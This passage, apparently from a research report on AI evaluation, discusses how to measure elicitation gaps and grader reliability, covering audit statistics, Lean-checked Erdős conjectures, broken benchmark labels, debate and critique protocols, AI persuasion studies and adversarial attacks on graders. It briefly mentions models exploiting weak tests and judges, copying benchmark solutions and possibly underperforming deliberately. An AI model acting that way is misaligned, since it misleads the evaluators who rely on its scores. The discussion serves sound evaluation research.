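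To measure an elicitation gap, the laboratory needs to audit the grader separately for each elicitation method, because a harness that produces more polished plans may also lead the grader to pass bad plans more often. Suppose the grader passes 55% of the plans from a plain prompt and 70% of those from a harness. If audits show that it overrates the first set by 4 points and the second by 12, the true rates are 51% and 58%, and the gain shrinks from 15 points to 7. With a standard error of 4.0 points on each rate, the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points, so the remaining gain could be due to chance. Experts would have to carry out about 420 plans per method to reduce the standard error of the difference to 3 points.

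The laboratory also shouldn't use the same 100 labels to improve the grader and then to correct it. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) reused labels in a similar way on housing-price data and got confidence intervals that were too narrow. A small audit can also miss rare disasters. If 1 plan in 100 passes the grader but would do serious damage, a random sample of 100 plans has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

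### Inferring from the checkable tasks

Often a random sample is impossible because nobody can check some of the tasks, so testers check what they can. Suppose a laboratory can check 30% of its tasks, and the model succeeds on 80% of those. If u is its unknown success rate on the remaining tasks, its overall rate is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7u = 0.24 + 0.7u.

Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, overall success could be between 24% and 94%. Checking more tasks of the same kind would make the 80% more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. Prediction-powered inference doesn't help, because the grader may make different mistakes on the tasks nobody can check. Song and colleagues report that when labels are missing for reasons related to the outcome, every method gives biased estimates, including ordinary inference from the labelled cases alone.

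Only assumptions about the unchecked tasks can narrow the range:

- If the model does no better on them than on the checkable tasks, overall success is at most 80%.
- If its success rate on them is within 20 points of the checkable rate, overall success is between 66% and 94%.
- If both hold, it is between 66% and 80%.

The assumption that the model does no better on uncheckable tasks than on checkable ones is often plausible, because developers can use only the checkable ones for reinforcement learning. The 20-point limit is much harder to defend, because a laboratory that has never seen a reliable label for a strategy memo has little basis for estimating how much the model's success on memos differs from its success on code.

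Grouping tasks by difficulty makes such assumptions more believable. The 80% may be high mainly because easy tasks are easier to check, as in this example with 1,000 tasks:

| Difficulty | All tasks | Checkable tasks | Successes on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 | 200 | 186 (93%) |
| Medium | 300 | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| Hard | 400 | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 240 (80%) |

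If the checkable tasks in each group are typical of that group, overall success is 0.3 × 93% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%, or about 61%, which is 19 points lower than the raw figure. If the rates for checkable and unchecked tasks differ by up to 15 points within each group, overall success is between 50% and 71%. Without any such assumption, the range is still 24% to 94%, however finely the laboratory divides the tasks.

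Someone also has to rate each task's difficulty before seeing the model's results, for instance by estimating how long an expert would need. Tasks that take people a long time aren't always hard for models, so these ratings may group tasks poorly. A group with no checkable tasks gets no estimate, and decisions about research strategy may well form such a group.

The laboratory can do better if the "uncheckable" tasks are only very expensive to check. It could draw 30 of the 700 unchecked tasks at random and have a panel spend weeks on each. If the model had succeeded on 15 of them, the estimated overall success rate would be about 59%, with a standard error of 6.4 points. Those 30 expensive labels would be more useful than hundreds of cheap labels from tasks outside the unchecked group. If no panel could settle 200 of the 1,000 tasks at any price, those tasks would still leave a 20-point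 range in the overall success rate.

### Open problems that a computer can check

Some difficult tasks are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has built a benchmark from 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that nobody had settled as of August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires a model to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. There is no answer key for a model to have memorised, but a program can still check whether an answer is right.

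Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra again on most of the conjectures with larger budgets and variations of the agent. Across all attempts, including the first run, it solved five:

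| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The $300 run therefore missed more than half of the problems Astra is known to be able to solve. On the full set, the elicitation gap was at least 3/68, or 4.4 percentage points. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

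Because budgets, agent variations and the number of attempts all changed, we can't tell from the extra solutions which change helped. An accident in the first run allows a cleaner comparison. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra therefore had nearly twice the intended budget, and it disproved problem 1 at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left this solution out of the official score because it cost more than $300. In a single run, Astra thus solved two conjectures within $300 and a third with more money. The comparison is still imperfect, because Astra's budget tool showed only about $160 spent when the true figure was $300, and Astra might have worked differently if the tool had shown the real figure.

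Repeated attempts mattered too. If we take the success rates in the table at face value, one attempt per problem would solve an average of about 3.2 of the five (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.33 + 0.33). Solving all five requires running several attempts and identifying the ones that worked. The Lean checker identifies them automatically, but nobody could reliably do the same for several drafts of a funding memo.

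The failures are less informative. Astra did not solve 63 of the conjectures. It made two to five complete attempts at each of 56 of these, for a total of 172 attempts. A model that solves a problem one time in three will still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Astra may therefore be able to solve some of the 56 with more attempts, even in the same harness.

A failed attempt also doesn't prove that the model lacked the mathematical idea. It may have found a correct argument but been unable to write it in Lean, especially if the argument used known results that the Lean library lacks. An OpenAI model's solution to another of Erdős's problems, the unit distance conjecture, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, and Epoch AI reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. The benchmark may therefore understate a model's mathematical ability, even though the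 passes are almost certainly correct.

Even so, failures are easier to interpret in the Lean format than on some other sets of open problems. Those sets ask for a concrete object that a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. If no such object exists, a model will fail however well it is elicited. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, one of these sets, estimates that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind. In Lean, a model can also succeed by proving a conjecture false, so nearly every task should have a solution.

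The results also depend heavily on which problems the testers choose. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems with a success rate of 1–2%, mostly on easier problems. Comparing that rate with Astra's 3% would greatly understate the progress, because Bloom deliberately chose hard problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* quotes Tao, a mathematician, as saying that the difficulty of Erdős problems varies by "several orders of magnitude". He also warned that failures rarely get reported. The benchmark avoids this bias by fixing the list in advance and reporting every result.

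Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions by any human or AI. Many of the solutions came from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Most of the newly solved problems were therefore harder for Astra to solve under Epoch's conditions than for someone else under other conditions. We can't tell from the solutions whether the difference was due to the model, the budget or human help, so 17 is not a new upper limit on how many Astra can solve.

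The test leaves out some mathematical work. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that it measures whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find good ones, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. A laboratory has the same difficulty when it chooses what to work on next.

### Research judged by the people who know the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for labels on work much closer to the funding memo. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an AI agent and asked researchers who wrote the original paper to grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months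 on the question.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days in the open-source harness OpenClaw, with $3,000 for model use plus credits for running experiments. The authors scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

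The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested their hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and dropped them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways to detect changed data and, when these failed, concluded that there was no signal to detect, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

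It is unclear whether these failures come from a lack of ability or from weak elicitation, but several details suggest that elicitation had not reached its limit. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. Earlier pilot runs without the model's reasoning mode were noticeably worse. The instructions also required a paper and didn't allow the agent to give up, which may have encouraged it to write up a weak negative result. A fault in OpenClaw forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, losing some context each time.

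Other details suggest that the obvious fixes would not have been enough. Kirgis and colleagues had already told the agents to spend longer exploring, but the agents ignored this. After the pilots, they had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness, which helped little. They then repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness, which restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes, though it did find a dataset with real changes in it. These attempts were not a thorough search for the best performance the models could reach, especially since the researchers did far less work on the Codex harness and did not train the model for the task.

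Two questions are also a very small sample. Agents that succeed on 78% of such questions would still fail both about 5% of the time. The detailed records of what went wrong are stronger evidence than the score of zero out of two.

The experiment also tested AI reviewers as possible graders. The agents' reviewing assistant, which was given only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but it usually gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Since both final papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the assistant could recognise a good one; a program that rejected everything would have matched the experts' decisions just as often. To use an AI reviewer in prediction-powered inference, the laboratory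 would need experts to grade a mixture of good and bad papers.

The human labels may also be biased. The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of them also co-authored the study. The core team discloses that some of its members doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team released the reviews so that others could check them.

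Blind peer review avoids some of these biases but produces noisy labels. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can exploit this noise by submitting many papers. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. An accepted AI-written paper is therefore weak evidence of the model's ability unless the developer also discloses the rejections.

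### Errors in the labels

Even labels that look objective can be wrong. FrontierMath, an older Epoch AI benchmark, contains difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, the organisation had corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 19 of these among the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group.

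Such errors can lower the highest score a model can reach. If all 19 had made the benchmark reject correct answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on Tier 4. A tester who saw scores level off there might have thought she had fully elicited the model, or that it had reached the limit of its ability. On the corrected problems, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

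The software benchmark SWE-bench Pro fails some correct solutions and passes some incorrect ones. OpenAI found problems with its predecessor and recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, also from OpenAI, describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then examined separately. A researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. The engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

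Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular way of writing the code, so they failed correct solutions. Others barely tested the requested feature and passed incomplete solutions. The engineers named this second fault as the main issue in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review found it in 4.1%.

The best models' score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes must have come from tasks they considered broken. The agents counted fewer broken tasks, which lowers that minimum to 56. Some models may have guessed the missing requirements, and others may have benefited from weak tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had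 already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Label errors also distort the elicitation gap. Suppose the labels reject a share a of correct answers and accept a share b of wrong ones. If the true success rate is p, the recorded rate is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

If better elicitation raises p, the recorded gain is only (1 − a − b) times the true one. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a real improvement from 50% to 70% is recorded as 45% to 59%, a gain of 14 points instead of 20. The share of the gap that a method recovers (PGR) does not change, because the same factor shrinks its numerator and denominator, but this holds only if the error rates are the same for every method. A method that learns to exploit weak tests raises b for its own answers, which raises its PGR even if its work is no better.

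The same caution applies to the 100 research plans. Prediction-powered inference uses the experts' verdicts to correct the grader's, so if the experts wrongly pass some plans, the estimate will include their errors and its confidence interval will not account for them. The laboratory could ask a second panel to repeat some of the trials without seeing the first panel's verdicts. Where the panels disagree, at least one verdict is wrong, but this comparison would not reveal mistakes that both panels make.

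An audit of labels, like an audit of answers, needs a random sample. OpenAI's engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so their figures leave out any broken tasks among the 445 it didn't flag. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and classified 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable, but it used different criteria, so its result doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. Engineers could estimate that number by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks. If they found 3 broken tasks among 60, the estimate for all 445 would be about 22, which would add 3 percentage points to the share of the benchmark that is broken.

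## Testing answers and graders with an adversary

When a laboratory can't test a plan by carrying it out, it can ask an opponent to look for mistakes in the plan. If the funding memo misreports an experiment, for example, the opponent can quote the sentence alongside the original paper, and a reader can compare the two in a few minutes without judging the rest of the memo.

An opponent can also attack the grader by looking for bad memos that would get high scores. The laboratory uses this attack to learn whether the grader's scores can be trusted, just as it attacks an answer to learn whether the answer is right. Both are forms of adversarial evaluation.

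### Answers that no critic can defeat

Marro and colleagues built a benchmark that needs no answer key. They call an answer critique-resilient if no critic produces a valid objection to it with a fixed amount of effort. Each objection needs a witness, which is evidence that a judge can check by reading only a small part of the answer, such as a counterexample to one step of a proof. Many people could check whether one step of a 50-page proof follows from the step before, even if nobody can confirm that the whole proof is valid.

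Language models set the questions, answer them, criticise the answers and do most of the judging:

1. Model A writes a question and its own answer.
2. All the other models look for faults in both. If the judges uphold even one objection, the researchers drop the question, so A can't win by asking something unanswerable.
3. Model B answers the question. If it gives up, A wins.
4. A either accepts B's answer, in which case B wins, or objects to it. A can object that the answer contains an error, or that it is too obscure to check, for example because it asserts a major step without justification.
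5. A and B debate the objection for up to five turns each, and models that are not involved in the dispute vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands. Otherwise, human experts decide.

The results feed into a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings:

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ)).

Here β is B's strength at answering, α is A's strength as an examiner, and δ is how much harder this question is than A's others. B has a 50% chance of winning if β equals α + δ, 73% if β is 1 higher than that sum, and 88% if it is 2 higher. Fitting the model to the results gives each question's difficulty, so nobody has to rate the questions in advance.

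The rating α combines two skills, writing hard questions and spotting errors, because the results can't separate them. When B's answer survives, the question may have been easy or A may have missed a mistake.

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, which gave 352 questions and 2,464 pairings of a question with an answering model. After the researchers dropped faulty questions, 1,897 pairings remained, and the answering model won 1,226 of them (64.6%). The judging models unanimously upheld 566 objections and rejected 10, and only 44 went to humans. The human judging took about 90 hours in total.

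The ratings correlated well with scores on three mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). They also predicted 92% of the results on questions left out of the calculation, while always guessing that the answering model would win predicted 65%. But models as far apart as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 are easy to rank, and the four strongest clustered at the top. Two elicitation methods applied to the same model may differ by much less, so a laboratory would need a more sensitive test to compare them.

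The researchers also looked for surviving wrong answers by checking whether answers to the same question contradicted each other. GPT-5.4, which was stronger than any model in the test, found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers, or 4.2%. The rate was 14–18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. As with a second panel of experts, this check can't detect a mistake that both models make.

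### What survival says about the gap

Suppose a share p of a model's answers is correct. A critic finds the flaw in a wrong answer with probability d, and the judge recognises that flaw with probability r. If correct answers always survive, the earlier formula for label errors (with a = 0 and b = 1 − dr) gives a survival rate of

p + (1 − p)(1 − dr).

With p = 0.5, d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, 64% of answers survive and 78% of the survivors are correct. Now suppose a new harness leaves p unchanged but makes flaws harder to find, so d falls to 0.4. The survival rate rises to 82%, but only 61% of survivors are correct. A tester who compared survival rates would see an 18-point gain from elicitation, even though the share of correct answers before testing had not changed.

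Adding critics helps only if they miss different flaws. Three critics that each find half the flaws independently would together miss 12.5% of them, but three that all find the same half would still miss 50%.

Marro and colleagues checked their critics against GPT-5.4's judgement. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's verdicts on answers, while the share of questions the models themselves answered correctly ranged from 16% to 99%. GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts. This suggests that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, a critic that sees mostly correct answers can reach a high agreement rate by accepting nearly all of them, so these figures don't measure how often the critics would find a rare or subtle flaw.

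Even with perfect critics and judges, an answer that survives criticism is evidence only of the model's present performance, S(e) in the earlier notation, not of its ceiling. A memo may contain no mistake that anyone can find and still recommend a much less valuable programme than the model could have devised with better elicitation.

A laboratory could use the method to compare elicitation set-ups by entering the same model once with each. If the model had a β of 0.5 with a plain prompt and 1.5 with a harness, its chance of surviving on a question with a total difficulty of 1 would rise from 38% to 62%. But the ratings are relative to the other entrants, so they contain no information about a better harness that nobody entered.

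The method also needs errors that a critic can show by citing a specific flaw. A critic of the funding memo could point out a misquoted result, a miscalculated budget or a contradiction between two pages. The claim that one research line deserves more money than another may be wrong without containing any such flaw. Marro and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and leave open whether it would work for policy analysis or ethical reasoning.

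### Letting a program keep score

On some tasks, a program can replace the judge. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, had language models write short pieces of code and ask each other what the code would output. Running the code gives the right answer, so a model gets no credit for a persuasive but wrong explanation.

The model that sets a question also supplies nine wrong options. Each solver chooses between the right answer and three of the wrong ones, and repeats this with different sets of wrong options until the researchers have a stable estimate of how often it is right. A filter rejects questions too similar to the same model's earlier ones. The researchers tell each model in the prompt that it will earn points for valid questions and correct answers. The aim is for each model to find questions that it can answer but its rivals can't.

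In a 50-round game between six models, Claude Sonnet 4 won by a wide margin. Gould and colleagues also had four weaker models play without Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, then gave those two the questions the weaker models had written. The resulting ranking barely changed when the two stronger models joined the game and set their own questions. Questions from weaker models can therefore distinguish between stronger ones, at least when the weaker models don't have to judge the answers.

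The choice of examiner still affects the results. When the researchers kept a model's questions only if that model could usually answer them, most models did best, relative to the others, on their own questions. Individual questions also revealed differences that an overall ranking would hide. Gemini 2.0 Flash always answered one question correctly and Sonnet 3.5 always got it wrong, although Sonnet 3.5 ranked higher overall.

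The game tests models in only one set-up. A model that can run code would solve these tasks trivially, so its ceiling is close to 100% even if it does badly without tools. The examiners may also be poorly elicited. Giving them more information about earlier rounds barely changed the ranking, and Gould and colleagues caution that their prompt may not have drawn out the strategic play they wanted. If all the models share a blind spot, they may never ask a question that exposes it.

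### Debate before a weaker judge

Most hard tasks need a judge who can weigh arguments. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or weaker model decides which answer is right. This would help measurement if the judge picked the right answer more often than it could alone, because its decisions would then be better labels.

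Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in early experiments, where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. Human judges often erred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

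Much of debate's early success came from tasks in which the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. They could quote passages to the judge, so debate may have helped by supplying evidence rather than by improving the judge's reasoning. The advantage was smaller or absent when judges could see all the material.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model proposes an answer and argues for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues without a critic.

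The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles, all with known answers. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly. They also reviewed a selection of transcripts to see how often judges worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict.

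| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain from debate, in points | Judges that checked for themselves, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
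| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because the two conditions held or failed together, these five pairings are too few to tell which matters more.

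Where debate worked, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. A laboratory that only wants labels could therefore save money by asking for one critique.

In the successful pairings, the judge's final macro-F1 was within about 3 points of the critic's. The judge had mostly gained access to the critic's ability, so a laboratory grading its best model would need a critic that can find that model's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge, but this check requires true answers, which makes it awkward to use for research strategy.

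In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics rather than code or puzzles. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each pair. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken general belief, for example, that supersonic airliners had never existed.

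The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single consultant produced no improvement (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Even after a debate, an individual judge's verdict is a very noisy label. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Results were mixed when models acted as judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this change was not statistically significant.

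Marro and colleagues had better results with weak judges. When they replaced their human judges with a single model, even GPT-3.5, the rankings hardly changed. Humans had settled only 44 of the objections to answers, however, so this was not a demanding test. Their judges also had an easier job, deciding only whether one specific mathematical objection was valid. Carro and colleagues' judges had to choose between two complete accounts of an unfamiliar subject, which is closer to judging a funding memo.

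### When persuasion outruns truth

Debate relies on the assumption that a good argument for the truth will usually beat a good argument for a falsehood. Carro and colleagues found reason to doubt this when they had panels of model judges discuss a debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The researchers had planted the judges' initial beliefs, and some judges may have held the wrong ones more firmly, so the result doesn't prove that falsehoods are generally more persuasive.

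*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger persuasion experiments, with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI changed people's opinions more than any group of human persuaders did. It still had a lead of 4.1 percentage points over the debaters after they had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place.

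AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters before coaching. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

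Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. If the reader of a funding memo responds the same way, a harness that adds arguments will raise the memo's score whether or not the arguments are true.

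These conversations were closer to consultancy than to debate, because no opponent was there to challenge false claims. Unlike debate judges, the listeners were giving opinions on policy, not trying to identify a correct answer. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that most of the effect faded within months, but a grader usually scores an answer straight away.

Carro and colleagues capped their debaters at 100 words per turn. A length limit like this can remove the advantage of saying more, but it doesn't help the judge recognise which of the remaining claims are false. Requiring a witness for each important claim helps more directly, though only where witnesses exist.

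A laboratory can measure the problem on questions with known answers by having the same model argue for both right and wrong answers. Suppose judges accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If half the answers are right, an accepted answer has a 75% chance of being correct. Better elicitation might make the model more persuasive and raise the two rates to 98% and 60%. Judges would then accept more answers, but an accepted answer would have only a 62% chance of being correct.

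Training debaters to win could cause the same problem. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Attacking the grader

The laboratory can test for this weakness before it relies on a grader. It chooses tasks where it can establish an output's true quality by other means, such as information withheld from the grader or a much more expensive check. It then asks an adversary to search for poor outputs that the grader would score highly. If a determined search finds none, a high score is better evidence of good work.

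Let G(x) be the grader's score for an output x and Q(x) its true quality, both out of 10. The result of the search is

W(g) = the lowest Q(x) found among outputs with G(x) ≥ g.

If W(8) is 7, the opponent found no output that scored at least 8 and whose true quality was below 7. If W(8) is 2, a memo with a score of 8 could still be very bad. The search can show that a grader is unreliable, but it can't prove that it is safe, because a better search might find a lower value.

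An adversarial search can find rare errors that a random audit may miss. These errors matter more under some elicitation methods, such as generating many drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one. If 1 draft in 100 is bad but gets the top score, there is an 87% chance that a set of 200 drafts contains at least one of these bad drafts.

The test supports a conclusion about real work only if the opponent is at least as good at finding the grader's weaknesses as the model whose work the laboratory wants to grade. The opponent must also be trying, which is uncertain if it is a model that may underperform deliberately. And misleading the grader must be no harder on the test tasks than on the real ones. For example, a grader that can spot every bad mathematical proof may still overrate a bad research strategy.

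Contradictions can expose some weaknesses even without labels. For example, a grader might give 9 out of 10 to two memos whose central claims can't both be true. But a consistent grader might still favour the same mistaken view every time.

To measure an elicitation gap, the laboratory also needs to know whether the grader underrates good work. Suppose the plain-prompt memo scores 6, the harness memo scores 8, and the search gives a W(8) of 7. This suggests that the harness memo is worth at least 7, but the plain memo might also be worth 7 if the grader took off a point for its dry style. The laboratory would need a second search, for excellent outputs that get low scores, before it could say that the harness had improved the advice.

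A grader that does well in both searches could also provide rewards for training, and the trained model might then reach a higher ceiling. But training is also a search for high scores, and it may be more thorough than the opponent's. The laboratory would have to repeat the test with an opponent at least as capable as the trained model before trusting the grader's scores.

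## Estimating accuracy from agreement, consistency and model size

Suppose two AI models judge whether each of 100 research plans will work, and they disagree about 26 of them. One model must be wrong about each of those 26, so they made at least 26 errors in 200 verdicts, and their average accuracy is at most 87%. The laboratory can work this out without carrying out any of the plans. In general, if two judges agree on a share a of the questions, their average accuracy can't be higher than (1 + a)/2.

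*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this logic into an alarm for bad graders. In the worked example, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each graded 25 pairs of chatbot answers, preferring one answer or the other or calling a tie. Their verdicts differed so much that no answer key could make both graders more than 50% accurate on all three kinds of verdict. The alarm can't identify which grader is at fault. It may also go off because the questions have no right answers, which could well be true of questions about research strategy.

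Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because two judges who agree about every plan could both be wrong every time. To estimate accuracy from agreement, the laboratory has to assume something about how the judges' errors are related.

### Three judges with independent errors

The simplest assumption is that errors are independent, so a mistake by one judge doesn't make a mistake by another any more likely. On yes-or-no questions, two judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

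a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. Two judges give one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. A third judge adds one unknown but two more agreement rates, so there are now three equations for three accuracies. For the first judge, the solution is

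2p₁ − 1 = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)].

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three values of 2a − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first judge, √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third.

A square root can be positive or negative, so the laboratory must also assume that all three judges beat chance. Judges who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often. Judges could be this inaccurate on questions where a popular misconception misleads everyone.

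The estimates are also noisier than estimates from labels. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the first judge's estimated accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points if the laboratory had the answers. The laboratory would need about 7,000 unlabelled questions to match the precision of 1,000 labelled ones.

*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proved that estimates of this general kind converge on the true accuracies if the independence assumptions hold. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used the three-judge identity to produce training labels from many unreliable sources. Its method solves the identity for every suitable trio of sources and takes the average or median of the results, but it assumes the user knows which sources depend on each other.

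Now suppose all three judges give the same wrong answer on one question in ten and behave as before on the rest. Their true accuracies fall to 81%, 72% and 63%. But because they agree on every question in that tenth, their agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%. The formula then gives accuracies of about 90%, 83% and 74%. The best judge appears as accurate as before, although its error rate has nearly doubled.

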